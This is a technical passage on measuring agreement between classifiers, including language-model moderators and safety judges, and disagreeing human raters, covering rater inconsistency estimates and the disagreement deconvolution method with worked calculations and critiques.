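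This result is compatible with the identity because Bulla and colleagues make a different comparison. A model's score against the majority label can be higher than the share of people who agree with it, and readers can still underrate the model because they don't know how often people agree with each other. Beating the average rater also does not by itself show better moral judgment, since a model can do it by reliably siding with the majority. If people split 80 to 20 on every item, a model that always gives the popular answer will agree with 80% of them, while two randomly chosen people will agree with each other only 68% of the time.

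### Language models as moderators and graders

Developers now use large language models to moderate content and to grade the safety of other models' answers, and they check these graders against human labels. When a check gives only one of the two scores, an evaluator can sometimes work out the other.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior in AI systems, had three pairs of people label 90 model responses, with both people in a pair labeling the same 30. The benchmark's judge, a language model, matched the individual labels in 86.7% of 180 comparisons. Paired raters agreed with each other on 80 of the 90 responses (88.9%).

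On each of the ten disputed responses, the judge must have matched exactly one of the two people, which accounts for ten of its 156 matches. The remaining 146 come from the 80 responses on which the pairs agreed, so the judge matched the pair on 73 of them, or 91.3%. An evaluator who dropped the disputed responses for lack of a majority would report 91% instead of 87%.

A similar calculation works for *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that process sound and images. Five language models vote on binary questions such as whether a response is harmful, and their majority matched the majority of three human raters in 92.2% of 500 samples. The human raters' kappa was .84. With two labels, chance agreement is at least 50%, so this kappa implies that pairs of raters disagreed at most 8% of the time. With three raters, the average minority share is half of the pairwise disagreement, here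 at most 4%. Because the raters disagreed so rarely, the models' agreement with individual raters' labels should be within about four points of 92.2%.

Outside moderation, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 language models and three doctoral students the same instructions for 14 text-classification tasks from political science, with 100 texts per task. Here too, all the models except an older, weaker one agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The models disagreed with the students more often on texts the students disagreed about, much as BERT made more errors on disputed posts.

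Both scores are available for a hate speech task in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026). The rater scored was a human expert, but a classifier that produced the same labels would have received the same scores. Crowd workers labelled German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not, and the expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert matched the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of these comments, but on average agreed with only 84.6% of the individual workers. Eleven of the expert's 14 disagreements with the majority were on comments that had also divided the crowd.

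Hakimi and colleagues also trained classifiers on labels from people and from GPT-5.2, and scored both kinds against the crowd. About 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels produced better classifiers than 3,800 human labels for three of the four base models, by .024 to .045 on macro F1. They repeated the comparison with probabilities estimated from the individual votes. In the version that treated all raters alike, GPT-5.2's labels still did better for the same three models, but only by .003 to .032, and the low end of that range is too small to matter.

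Which language model scores best can also depend on whether raters agree. Ruiz (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, two families of models that process text and images, on classifying social media content. The larger models tended to do best when raters agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized ones when raters disagreed. A benchmark that keeps only posts with a clear consensus could therefore lead a platform to pick the wrong model for posts that raters disagree on.

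These results are too few and too varied to establish how large the gap usually is for language models that moderate content. Evaluators should also check that both scores cover the same items, because a difference in coverage could produce part of the gap. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), five annotators could call an example safe, unsafe or uncertain. The majority measure leaves out examples with no single most common answer, while the individual measure leaves out only the "uncertain" answers. An example with two safe votes, two unsafe votes and one uncertain vote is therefore left out of the first measure but contributes four judgments to the second.

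### Whose agreement the score measures

The TikTok study illustrates how much individual agreement can depend on a few raters. All six crowd workers lived in Germany. Five were white and one was Asian, and Hakimi and colleagues did not select them for political balance. In the main round, one worker called 37% of comments anti-immigrant, compared with 16% to 29% for the other five. The difference was greatest on certain topics, including welfare and economic competition, where the same worker saw hostility in 65% of comments across the whole study and the others saw it in 18% to 33%. With so few raters, replacing one person could noticeably change a classifier's score. Hiring more people from the same source would reduce this random variation but would not correct for groups that the source underrepresents.

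Even a perfectly representative pool gives large groups more influence than small ones. Suppose a post insults a minority that makes up 10% of users. The classifier leaves it up, and 90% of other users agree with this decision, but only 20% of the minority do. Individual agreement is

.9 × .9 + .1 × .2 = 83%.

Four out of five of the people this decision affects most reject it, although it looks popular. The score would rise to 90% if the rater pool contained nobody from the minority, and fall to 55% if the evaluator gave the two groups equal weight. An evaluator who knows the raters' groups can report a separate score for each one, so that anyone who prefers different weights can recalculate the average.

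Separate scores require enough raters in each group. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images, whose makers recruited 23 to 25 raters from each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. This allows comparisons that a random sample of the same size might not support, but a simple average over DIVE's raters gives every combination nearly the same weight, however many people belong to it. To estimate agreement in the general public, an evaluator would have to reweight the groups by their share of the population.

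*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) found group differences of this kind in real safety ratings of images, where demographic groups of crowd workers had low agreement with one another. When several members of a group rated the same image, the study used the group's most common rating. This makes groups easier to compare, but it hides disagreement within each group, just as a majority label hides disagreement among all raters.

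In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) show how a pooled result can hide a problem with one group. Their test takes three human labels per item, replaces one with a language model's label, and checks whether agreement among the three falls by more than a small margin. They applied it to DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, in which the raters' age, education, gender and race define 13 groups. Gemma-3-12B, Gemini-3.1-Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 passed when the human labels came from the whole pool. When they repeated the test within each group, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13. The other three models failed among Latinx raters.

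Omar and colleagues conclude that these models are misaligned with that group. The evidence is suggestive, since all three failed in the same place, but a model can also fail this test because the data are too noisy to show that it is good enough. Agreement among the human raters was already low across the whole pool (Krippendorff's alpha = .20). The paper's simulations give clearer evidence about pooling itself. When raters came from two groups with different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed the pooled test, while a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed if the larger group dominated the pool.

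## Measuring how often raters contradict themselves

To correct raw disaggregation for inconsistent raters, an evaluator has to know how often people would change their labels, which a single round of labeling can't show. Six of ten raters might call a comment toxic because six are sure that it is and four are sure that it isn't, or because all ten are torn and each would call it toxic six times out of ten. If they label the comment again, nobody changes their answer in the first case, but about 48% do in the second (.6 × .4 + .4 × .6).

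Survey researchers have long known about this problem. Gordon and colleagues credit Guttman (1946), in *The test-retest reliability of qualitative data*, with showing that one round of answers can put upper and lower limits on a group's agreement on quantitative questions, such as most in a census. For qualitative questions, such as those about attitudes, finding the upper limit requires asking people twice.

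### From repeated answers to a flip probability

Gordon and colleagues define a rater's primary label for an item as the one they would give most often if they labeled it many times, attentively and with no memory of earlier answers. The flip probability, f, is the chance that a collected label differs from the rater's primary label. An evaluator can't observe f directly but can observe the self-disagreement rate, r, which is how often a rater gives a different label when shown the same item again.

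With two possible labels, a rater can give the same answer twice in two ways. Both answers may be the primary label, with probability (1 − f)², or both may be flips, with probability f². The remaining cases are contradictions:

r = 1 − (1 − f)² − f² = 2f(1 − f).

Solving this quadratic equation for f gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

(The other solution is above .5, which is impossible because the primary label is the more frequent one.)

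In the Jigsaw data, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments that between 55% and 60% of raters called toxic. The square root of 1 − .582 is .647, so the flip probability f is about .177 (Gordon and colleagues give .176). More than one in six labels on these comments is therefore not the rater's primary label. f is a little over half of r because a contradiction requires exactly one flip, while two flips produce matching labels and aren't counted.

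With more than two labels, two flipped labels can also differ from each other. If there are C labels and a flip is equally likely to produce any of the other C − 1, the equation becomes r = 2f − f² × C/(C − 1). This differs little from the two-label equation when f is small.

### How consistent are raters?

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had bilingual crowd workers judge 96 texts as hateful or not, then repeat the task two to eight weeks later. The 22 people who passed every attention check gave the same answer 74.5% of the time, so r is .255 and f is .15. The second time, half of the texts were in the other language (English or German), and people were slightly more consistent on those, contrary to what the researchers expected. On texts that stayed in the same language, self-agreement was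 72.3%, which puts f at about .17. The group's majority label was steadier, changing on about 12% of the texts.

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found a very similar rate when 16 crowd workers repeated four tasks after two weeks. Self-agreement was 74.4% on offensive language and 74.2% overall. It never exceeded 80.5% on any task, even though two of the four were linguistic tasks that researchers usually consider objective. The study deliberately used items on which earlier raters had disagreed, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary items.

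The same 16 people agreed with each other on 68.3% of the offensive-language labels, only six points less than they agreed with themselves. We can use these two figures to estimate how often their settled opinions differed. If everyone has the same f, two raters give different labels with probability

r + d(1 − 2r),

where d is the chance that their primary labels differ. Observed disagreement was 31.7% and r was .256, so d is about .125. Two raters disagreed on nearly a third of the items, but on this estimate their primary labels differed on only an eighth. The calculation is rough and the study was small. Still, wavering could account for much of what raw disaggregation counts as difference of opinion, even though, as we saw earlier, some of the disagreement about offensive language follows predictably from who is rating.

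People can be far more consistent on other tasks. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert in Latin and syntax marked up the grammar of medieval documents. When the same phrases came up again weeks or months later, the expert chose the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and always attached each word to the same place in the sentence. The paper treats these figures as an upper bound because formulaic phrases are the easiest to label consistently. Still, they show that a careful person can stay consistent over a long interval when rules decide the answer. Expertise may also help with labeling abusive language. Abercrombie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which closely supervised experts reached a self-agreement kappa of .89, compared with .49 for the crowd workers in their own study.

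### Memory and the time between repeats

The formula for f assumes that the second answer is independent of the first. A rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which makes r too low. Suppose the true f is .2, so r should be .32. If raters answer half of the repeats from memory, the observed r falls to .16 and the formula gives an f of only .09.

Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 publications on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. Fifteen of the 56 did not include enough information to work out the time between the original and repeat labels. In most of the others, raters gave both in the same session.

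Two of the studies in the review compared different intervals. One had people match words between a text and its translation, and their consistency fell steadily from one week to two weeks to a month. The other collected ratings on a scale, and inconsistency grew as the interval lengthened from a few minutes to a few days. Fading memory could explain both results, but over a longer period people may also change their minds. If they do, the formula counts the new opinion as a flip, and r overstates how much they waver. Gordon and colleagues recognise that primary labels can change, but note that most crowdsourcing projects assume they stay fixed while the work is under way.

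An interval of two weeks seems a reasonable compromise. In the hate speech study, self-agreement did not decline further between two and eight weeks, although there were few data points and the word-matching study did find a decline after two weeks. Participants also drop out over long intervals. Only 16 of the 30 people who started the four-task study finished both rounds, and those who return may be more conscientious than those who don't.

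Raters' memory of their earlier answers could also affect the Jigsaw estimates. Gordon and colleagues point out that many datasets include repeated questions as attention checks. These checks may come soon after the original question, so an f from such data is best read as a low estimate unless the evaluator knows how much time passed between the two.

### Pooling repeats from similar items

Ideally, every rater would label every item several times, so that f could be estimated separately for each combination of rater and item. Few projects could afford this. The Jigsaw data contain 100,696 repeat labels, but very few comments have more than two. The first practical method in the 2021 paper therefore pools repeats from items with similar levels of disagreement. It assumes that people contradict themselves more often on contested comments than on obvious ones.

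1. Divide the items into groups, or strata, by how their raters split. Gordon and colleagues used 20 strata for Jigsaw, each five percentage points wide.
2. In each stratum, find the share of repeats in which the rater gave a different label. This is r.
3. Convert r into f with the formula.
4. Use that f for every item in the stratum, including items that nobody labeled twice.

Narrower strata group items that are more alike, but each contains fewer repeats, so its estimate is noisier. As a starting point, Gordon and colleagues recommend at least ten strata with at least 100 items each, and at least two repeat tests per item. They suggest using as many strata as these minimums allow, then varying the number to see how much the results change.

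The minimum of 200 repeats leaves a good deal of uncertainty. For an r of .291, the 5th to 95th percentile range is roughly .24 to .34, which corresponds to an f between .14 and .22. Gordon and colleagues recommend calculating the final score at both ends of this range. They also warn that badly chosen settings can inflate the score significantly, so competition organisers should fix them in advance.

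Less obviously, wide strata make the estimate of f too low. Suppose raters never flip on half of the items in a stratum and flip 40% of the time on the other half. The average f is .20. The average r is (0 + .48) / 2 = .24, which the formula converts to an f of .14. The estimate is too low because r increases less than proportionally with f, so converting the average r does not give the average f.

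The same thing happens when a stratum mixes consistent and inconsistent raters. In the hate speech study, individual raters' self-agreement ranged from 20% to 91.6%. The lowest figure doesn't fit the model, because someone who answered by tossing a coin would agree with themselves 50% of the time, and the formula has no solution when r is above .5. That rater may have misread the answer options, which the researchers had shuffled. In the four-task study, the range was much narrower, from 67.5% to 81.5%.

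Some evidence supports grouping items by how much raters disagree with each other. In the hate speech study, individuals tended to contradict themselves on the same texts that divided raters, with a correlation of .62. But this leaves much of the variation unexplained. In the four-task study, 30% of the offensive-language items had low agreement both between raters and within them, while another 18% had low agreement between raters whose own answers were stable. If a stratum contains both kinds of item, they get the same f, so the correction removes too little inconsistency from the first kind and too much real disagreement from the second.

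### Estimating f without repeats

Many datasets have no repeat labels. For these, Gordon and colleagues propose predicting each rater's labels and treating the prediction errors as flips. A program that always predicted each rater's primary label would be wrong only when a rater flipped, so its error rate would equal f.

The method approximates this program with singular value decomposition (SVD), a technique from recommender systems. The labels form a table with a row for each item and a column for each rater, and most cells are empty. The model represents each item and each rater by a short list of numbers, adjusts these numbers until their combinations reproduce the known labels as closely as possible, and then uses them to predict the missing labels. It predicts that a rater will keep agreeing with the people they have usually agreed with. This works best when opinions follow group lines,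 as they often do in politics. If someone firmly holds a view that no group shares, the model tends to predict the wrong label, and the method counts that view as a flip.

Researchers normally test such a model on labels held out from training. On the Jigsaw data, this gave an error rate of .222, far above the average f of .122 from repeat labels. Many raters had labeled only a few comments, so the model had little data about them. If .122 is correct, an error rate of .222 implies that the model got about 13% of the primary labels wrong, in addition to the errors that flips caused.

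Gordon and colleagues therefore used the error on the training data, which was .163. This is lower than the error on new labels would be, because the model has already adjusted to its training labels, including some of the flips. Researchers usually avoid training error because it makes a model look better than it is. Gordon and colleagues reply that they only need an accurate f, not a measure of how well the model predicts new labels. They still tune the model's settings on held-out data, since a model that memorised its training labels would have almost no training error and f would be far too low.

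The model's poor predictions raise the estimate, and its fit to the training labels lowers it. These two errors may not cancel, and even on Jigsaw they do not cancel completely, since .163 is a third higher than .122. The paper's other datasets give more reason for doubt. The last column of the table shows the share of raw labels that differ from their item's majority label.

| Dataset | f from repeats | f from SVD training error | Labels that differ from the majority |
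|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments | .122 | .163 | Not reported |
| Adult content on web pages | .054 | .226 | .209 |
| Credibility of news articles | No repeats | .302 | .509 |
| Meanings of ambiguous words | No repeats | .100 | .013 |
| Objects in photographs | No repeats | .114 | .099 |

On the web pages, the only other dataset with repeats, the SVD estimate is four times the estimate from repeat labels.

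The last column provides a check on f that doesn't require repeat labels. It shows the share of labels that a program would get wrong if it always predicted the majority label. By definition, no prediction can be right more often than the rater's primary label, so f should not be higher than the last column. (This assumes that both columns average over items in the same way, and it's only approximate when items have few raters.) The SVD estimate is above this limit on three datasets, most clearly on the ambiguous words, where at most about 1% of the labels can be flips but the estimate is 10%. Most of the SVD model's errors on that dataset must therefore be mistakes by the model rather than flips.

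One rough match does not justify using training error on other datasets. Doing so is especially risky for the news articles, because there are only 50 of them and no repeats to check the .302 against. A larger f removes more dissent from the labels, so overestimating f makes a classifier look better. An evaluator who has no repeats should preferably collect a small set of them, or at least compare the SVD estimate with the share of minority labels.

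### Checking the estimates against three or more answers

Gordon and colleagues also checked both methods on a part of the Jigsaw data where they could nearly observe primary labels. In 2,662 cases, spread over 577 comments, one person had labeled the same comment at least three times. They treated that person's most common answer as the primary label and found that 10.1% of the labels differed from it. For these comments, the pooled repeats gave an f of .112 and SVD gave .136.

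The pooled method may have done even better than these figures suggest. With only three answers, a person who flips twice appears to have the wrong primary label, so the two flips are counted as one. If everyone had given three answers and had the same f, the observed rate would average f(1 − f). An observed rate of .101 would then imply an f of .114, almost the same as the pooled estimate.

However, this check uses the same kind of data as the estimate. If raters remembered their earlier answers, the observed rate and the pooled estimate would both be too low but would still match. The check supports the arithmetic and the pooling, but testing the independence assumption would require asking raters again after longer intervals.

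### Does a contradiction mean a mistake?

Even a perfect measurement of r would not show why raters contradict themselves. If a rater would call a comment toxic seven times out of ten, there are at least three ways to score a classifier's decision on that comment against that rater.

| What the answers mean | Score for removing the comment | Score for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| The rater thinks it is toxic and slipped three times | 1 | 0 |
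| All ten answers are valid judgments | .7 | .3 |
| The rater would accept either decision | 1 | 1 |

The 2021 method uses the first row. Gordon and colleagues don't want to penalize a classifier for a rater's indecision, so they give it full credit for matching the primary label, though they concede that this may be unrealistic. They think fact-checkers who contradict themselves about an article probably focused on different parts of it each time, rather than making a mistake. Such a person might accept either label, as in the third row, but the method gives no credit for the less frequent one. Gordon and colleagues suggest that future versions could use the value each rater places on each possible decision.

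Resnick and colleagues use the second row for subjective tasks, averaging over the labels as they stand. They describe Gordon and colleagues as treating the observed labels as noisy stand-ins for each rater's subjective truth. The second row seems right if a person's reaction really varies with mood or context, because a classifier's decisions will also reach users in varying moods. It is wrong when raters misread comments or click the wrong label, and the first row handles those errors better.

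Repeated ratings can't easily distinguish subjective items from ambiguous ones. Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped they would. They expected raters to disagree with each other but not with themselves on subjective items, and to disagree with themselves as well on ambiguous items. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but their agreement was low (kappa was .26 for offensive language), and the final categories showed no significant relationship with how often raters agreed with each other or with themselves.

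Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) explain the third row more clearly in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They study language models that grade other systems' outputs, and separate three reasons why human labels vary: people interpret the task differently, they make errors, and they have to pick one answer when they consider several reasonable. They call the answers a person considers reasonable that person's response set. If the form makes people choose between "yes" and "no", those who consider both reasonable can't say so. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets then cannot be determined from the labels, even if nobody makes errors.

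Asking a rater the same question again doesn't reveal whether they accept both labels. If they do and choose afresh each time, their answers look like those of someone who often makes mistakes. If they always pick "toxic" out of habit, r is zero and they appear to have a firm opinion.

In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that random errors in human ratings, even at a rate of 30%, affected which grading model ranked best less than forcing a choice between answers did. The errors were only in the human ratings and were the same for every model, whereas people and models could differ in how they chose between two acceptable answers. The errors did substantially affect estimates of how common a property such as toxicity was. So an evaluator who only wants to rank classifiers may be able to tolerate some uncertainty about f, but one who wants to report how many people agree with a classifier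 has more reason to measure it.

They also applied their approach to the Civil Comments data. The published labels did not let them separate "not toxic" from "hard to say", so they could not estimate what share of the raters who gave these answers would also have accepted "toxic". They tried several values instead. When the assumed share was between 0 and 20%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same removal decisions as the raters on 61% to 68% of comments, the most of the five language models they tested. When the share was 40%, Mistral Small matched the raters on every comment and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on only 42%.

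Evaluators could instead ask raters whether they would accept more than one answer. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) did this for a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Raters could select several labels but chose only one in 83% of responses, and much of the variation came from differences between people rather than from individuals who were undecided. This counts against the third row as a general account of disagreement, although people may be less decided about toxicity than about logic. It also doesn't show that raters who chose one label would choose it again, so a toxicity study would have to let raters select more than one answer in both rounds to distinguish those who accept either decision from those who change their minds.

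## Removing raters' inconsistency before scoring: the disagreement deconvolution

Once an evaluator has an estimate of the flip probability f, some short algebra turns the labels that raters gave into an estimate of their primary labels. The disagreement deconvolution does this for every item in the test set and then scores the classifier against the result. The classifier's outputs stay the same, and only the labels change. Gordon and colleagues describe four steps:

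1. Estimate f for each item.
2. Use f to convert the item's observed verdict split into a split of primary labels.
3. Draw a new test set at random from these corrected splits.
4. Compute any ordinary metric against the new test set.

### From votes to primary labels

The method assumes that a rater gives their primary label with probability 1 − f. Otherwise they give one of the other C − 1 possible labels, each with the same probability. (The 2021 paper writes K for the number of labels.)

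Let p be the share of an item's collected labels that are "toxic", and p* the share of its raters whose primary label is "toxic". Some of the "toxic" labels come from raters who hold that view and did not flip. The rest come from raters who hold another view and flipped to this one:

p = (1 − f) p* + (1 − p*) f/(C − 1).

Solving for p* gives

p* = (p − f/(C − 1)) / (1 − Cf/(C − 1)).

With two labels, this is just (p − f)/(1 − 2f).

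Take a comment that six of ten raters call toxic. On Jigsaw comments with this split, repeated answers put f at .176, so the corrected shares are

- toxic: (.6 − .176) / (1 − .352) = .654
- not toxic: (.4 − .176) / (1 − .352) = .346.

After the correction, a classifier that removes the comment agrees with an estimated 65% of raters instead of 60%, and one that keeps it agrees with 35% instead of 40%. The correction raises the score of a classifier that sides with the majority and lowers it for one that sides with the minority. The uncorrected score is therefore a lower limit on the corrected score for the majority oracle, an imagined classifier that always outputs the majority label, but not for a real classifier, which can side with the minority.

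The 2021 paper gives .54, .28 and .18 for this example instead. The first two are .654 and .346 multiplied by 1 − f, and .18 is the share of labels that the method sets aside as not primary. The ratio of toxic to non-toxic is the same in both sets of numbers.

If f is 0, the formula returns the observed split, as raw disaggregation does. As f grows, the minority's share shrinks. On the six-to-four comment, it reaches zero when f is .4, which gives the same result as a majority vote. For larger values of f, the formula makes the minority's share negative, so Gordon and colleagues set negative shares to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. If nine of ten raters agree and f is .15, the formula gives 1.07 and −.07, which become 1 and 0.

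### Drawing the new test set

Gordon and colleagues recommend drawing at least ten labels per item from the corrected split. Our comment would get six or seven "toxic" labels out of ten on average. The evaluator then compares the classifier's single output with each of the ten labels, as if they were separate test cases.

The random draw adds a little noise. This hardly matters with thousands of items, but on a test set of 50 it could move accuracy by up to about two points. An evaluator can avoid this noise by putting p* directly into the earlier fractional formulas for precision, recall and ROC AUC.

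The version with three shares can also give contested comments too little weight if the evaluator pools all the labels that remain after discarding non-primary draws. An evaluator who draws ten times from .54, .28 and .18 and discards the non-primary draws has about eight labels left for this comment, but nearly ten for a comment on which raters never flip. In the hundred-item test, with f at .176 on the 50 split items and 0 on the others, the majority oracle's corrected score should be 82.7%, but pooling the remaining labels gives 84.4%. Redrawing the discarded labels solves this. The paper describes a test set with ten labels per comment, so its researchers may have done this.

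### Results on five datasets

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to three tasks about contested social questions and two on which people mostly agree. The table gives the majority oracle's scores, which would all be 1.0 if measured against majority labels.

| Dataset and metric | Raw labels | Adjusted, f from repeats | Adjusted, f from SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments, ROC AUC | .697 | .734 | .806 |
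| Jigsaw comments, precision | .710 | .774 | .806 |
| Jigsaw comments, recall | .413 | .494 | .623 |
| Credibility of news articles, accuracy | 49.1% | No repeats | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages, accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% | 83.5% |
| Meanings of ambiguous words, accuracy | 98.7% | No repeats | 99.7% |
| Objects in photographs (CIFAR-10H), accuracy | 90.1% | No repeats | 91.1% |

(The paper's text gives the Jigsaw precision from repeats as .734, but that is the ROC AUC. Its table of results has .774.)

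The credibility result shows how the formula works with more than two labels. Raters scored each article on a five-point scale, which Gordon and colleagues collapsed into three labels (credible, not credible and not sure), so C is 3. With the average f of .302, applying the formula to the average raw score gives (.491 − .151) / (1 − .453) = 62%, very close to the reported figure. Most of the 13-point rise therefore comes from the estimate of f, which was made without repeat labels for these 50 articles. The same calculation gives 56% with an f of .2 and 73% with an f of .4.

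On Jigsaw, even an oracle classifier that knows every majority vote finds only half of the toxic labels. The majority considers only about 8% of comments toxic in the repackaged version of the data, so even a small share of toxic labels on the remaining comments is enough to halve the recall. If the oracle flags 8 comments in 100, its precision and recall imply that the primary labels add up to the equivalent of about 12.5 toxic comments, of which 6.2 are among those it flags. The other 6.3 are spread over the 92 comments it doesn't flag, which means that an average of one rater in 15 considers each of those comments toxic.

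The same figures imply that the oracle would agree with about 92% of primary labels on Jigsaw, slightly more than the 91.1% for photographs. Gordon and colleagues did not compute accuracy for Jigsaw because harmless comments dominate the data. That is sensible, because a classifier that never flagged anything would agree with about 87% of the labels, while one that gave every photograph the same answer would agree with only about 10%. Still, the sharp contrast they found between toxicity and object recognition comes partly from using different metrics for the two tasks.

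### A trained classifier

The oracle is hypothetical, so Gordon and colleagues also tested a real toxicity classifier. It was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for text, based on the most popular design on the forum for Jigsaw's competition.

| Metric | Against majority labels | Disagreement-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | .973 | .726 |
| Precision | .527 | .514 |
| Recall | .827 | .499 |

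Precision hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. About 53% of the comments the LSTM flags are toxic by majority label. Counting dissenting raters lowers its credit on these comments but raises it on the other 47%, where a minority of raters agree with the flag. If about 77% of primary labels on the correctly flagged comments are toxic, as they are for the oracle, then about 22% must be toxic on the other flagged comments.

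Recall has no such compensation, because the total number of toxic labels now includes all the minority votes on comments that the LSTM leaves up, and each of those votes counts as a miss.

### What the fall from .95 to .73 compares

The paper's abstract gives its best-known result as a correction "from .95 to .73 ROC AUC", but the two scores come from different classifiers. The .95 is the best published model's score against majority labels, and the .73 is the majority oracle's score against primary labels. The oracle's score fell from 1.0 to .734.

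The LSTM's fall from .973 to .726 at least concerns a single classifier, but the oracle's ROC AUC is harder to interpret. ROC AUC measures how well a classifier ranks items, and the oracle only outputs one of two labels, so all the comments it flags are tied. If ties count as half right, the ROC AUC of such a classifier is the average of its recall and its specificity (the share of non-toxic labels that belong to comments it leaves up). With a recall of .494, the oracle couldn't have scored above .747 even with perfect specificity.

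Discarding the ranking can lower the score a lot. In the earlier example of four comments, the classifier's ROC AUC against the raters' votes was .92. Replacing its scores with its decisions to flag two comments and leave two up lowers the ROC AUC to .82, even though the raters' opinions haven't changed.

This may have happened to the LSTM too. Its original ROC AUC of .973 must have been calculated from its full range of scores, because a classifier with only two outputs and a recall of .827 could reach at most .914. But its adjusted precision and recall imply that its decisions alone would have an ROC AUC between about .71 and .73, assuming that 9% to 15% of primary labels are toxic, and the reported .726 is within this range. A model that ranks comments usefully on either side of its threshold should do better than that, so Gordon and colleagues may have scored the LSTM's rankings before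 the correction and its decisions afterwards. Part of the drop in ROC AUC would then have nothing to do with disagreement. The fall in recall, from .827 to .499, is better evidence of the effect of disagreement because recall depends on decisions in both cases.

### Checking the photographs

The 90.1% for CIFAR-10H seems low for pictures of cats and trucks, but the photographs are only 32 pixels wide. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) says they were chosen partly because people disagree about sharp images too rarely for a moderate number of answers to be informative. Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 judgments from 2,571 people, about 51 for each of 10,000 photographs, and dropped 14 people who failed too many attention checks.

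Their results also put a rough limit on the disagreement. Their best model for predicting the full range of people's answers had a cross-entropy of .27 on held-out photographs, which is possible only if people's answers are fairly predictable. By a standard inequality, on average at most .27/1.39, or about 19%, of the answers for a photograph differ from the majority. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found label uncertainty below 0.1 for more than 80% of the photographs. Both results are compatible with 90.1% but don't confirm it.

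### How well did the correction work?

Gordon and colleagues validated the whole method on the 2,662 Jigsaw cases they had used to check f, in which one person had labeled the same comment at least three times. They built an ideal test set from the person's most common answer in each case, and an ordinary test set from one of the person's answers picked at random. They then applied the deconvolution to the ordinary set and checked whether the result was closer to the ideal set. They kept the ideal labels out of the data they used to estimate f.

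| Comparison with the ideal test set | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|
| Oracle's accuracy | 27.4% closer |
| Oracle's ROC AUC | 35.5% closer |
| KL divergence of the label splits | From .66 to .38 |

(KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is 0 if they are identical.)

All three results favour the correction over raw labels. But almost three quarters of the error in accuracy and about two thirds of the error in ROC AUC remained after the correction. This is surprising because the estimate of f for these comments, .112, was close to the observed rate.

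Setting negative shares to zero may explain much of the remaining error. Suppose everyone's primary label for a set of comments is "toxic", f is .112, and each comment has five raters. On average, 11.2% of the votes are flips, and a perfect correction would remove all of them. On comments where nobody flipped, the formula gives the dissenters a share of −.14, which the method raises to zero. On comments where one rater flipped, it gives them .11. The negative values should have balanced the positive ones, but they can't once they are set to zero.

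| Raters per comment | Apparent dissent before correction | Apparent dissent after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.2% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 11.2% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 11.2% | 2.3% |

With five raters, the correction removes only 29% of the false dissent, even though f is exactly right. On the 577 validation comments, which had an average of 4.6 raters each, the correction removed 27.4% of the error in accuracy. The two percentages may be close partly by luck, since the validation comments also had real dissent and a different f in each stratum.

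An evaluator who only wants an average can avoid this problem by keeping the negative shares in the calculation until after averaging over items. The average dissent in this example is then exactly zero for any number of raters. A share of −.14 makes no sense for a single comment, but it causes no problem as one term in an average. Negative shares can't be kept when sampling ten labels from each comment, because nobody can draw labels from a negative share.

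Besides the problem of raters' memory, comments that the same person saw three or more times may not be typical of the dataset.

### Are all flips equally likely?

The formula assumes that people are as likely to flip from "toxic" to "not toxic" as the reverse. This is doubtful if people miss real insults more often than they see insults that aren't there.

Suppose 60% of raters would normally call a comment toxic, but they miss the insult 30% of the time. The other 40% mistakenly choose "toxic" 5% of the time. The expected share of "toxic" labels is then .6 × .7 + .4 × .05 = 44%. If we ask these raters twice, they contradict themselves 29% of the time, almost exactly as in the Jigsaw example, so the evaluator again gets an f of .176. The correction changes the 44% to 41%, which is further from the true share of 60%.

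With more labels, the assumption fails in a different way. Someone who misjudges a blurry photograph of a cat will probably call it a dog, but the deconvolution treats "truck" as equally likely. Peterson and colleagues built their project on the argument that the pattern of human errors shows which categories look alike.

Suppose everyone's primary label is "cat", f is .1, and every flip produces "dog". The raw labels are then 90% "cat" and 10% "dog". The formula assumes that flips are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, so it treats only 1.1 percentage points of the "dog" labels as flips. After truncation and rescaling, "cat" gets 90.9% instead of the correct 100%.

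Something like this probably happened with the real photographs. The SVD estimate of f was .114, while only 9.9% of the labels differed from the majority. If both numbers were accurate, all the disagreement would be inconsistency and the adjusted score should be close to 100%. But putting them into the formula gives 91.1%, the same as the reported score, if we assume that the minority labels on each photograph all go to one rival category. For adult content, where raters chose among five categories, the same assumption gives 79.9% with f estimated from repeats, compared with a reported score of 79.5%.

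Gordon and colleagues take the small adjustment for photographs as a sign of "very little error or inconsistency". The adjustment could equally be small because the formula can't detect inconsistency between similar categories. This weakens the comparison between the two kinds of task, though the raw scores still support it for ambiguous words, where raters agreed on almost everything.

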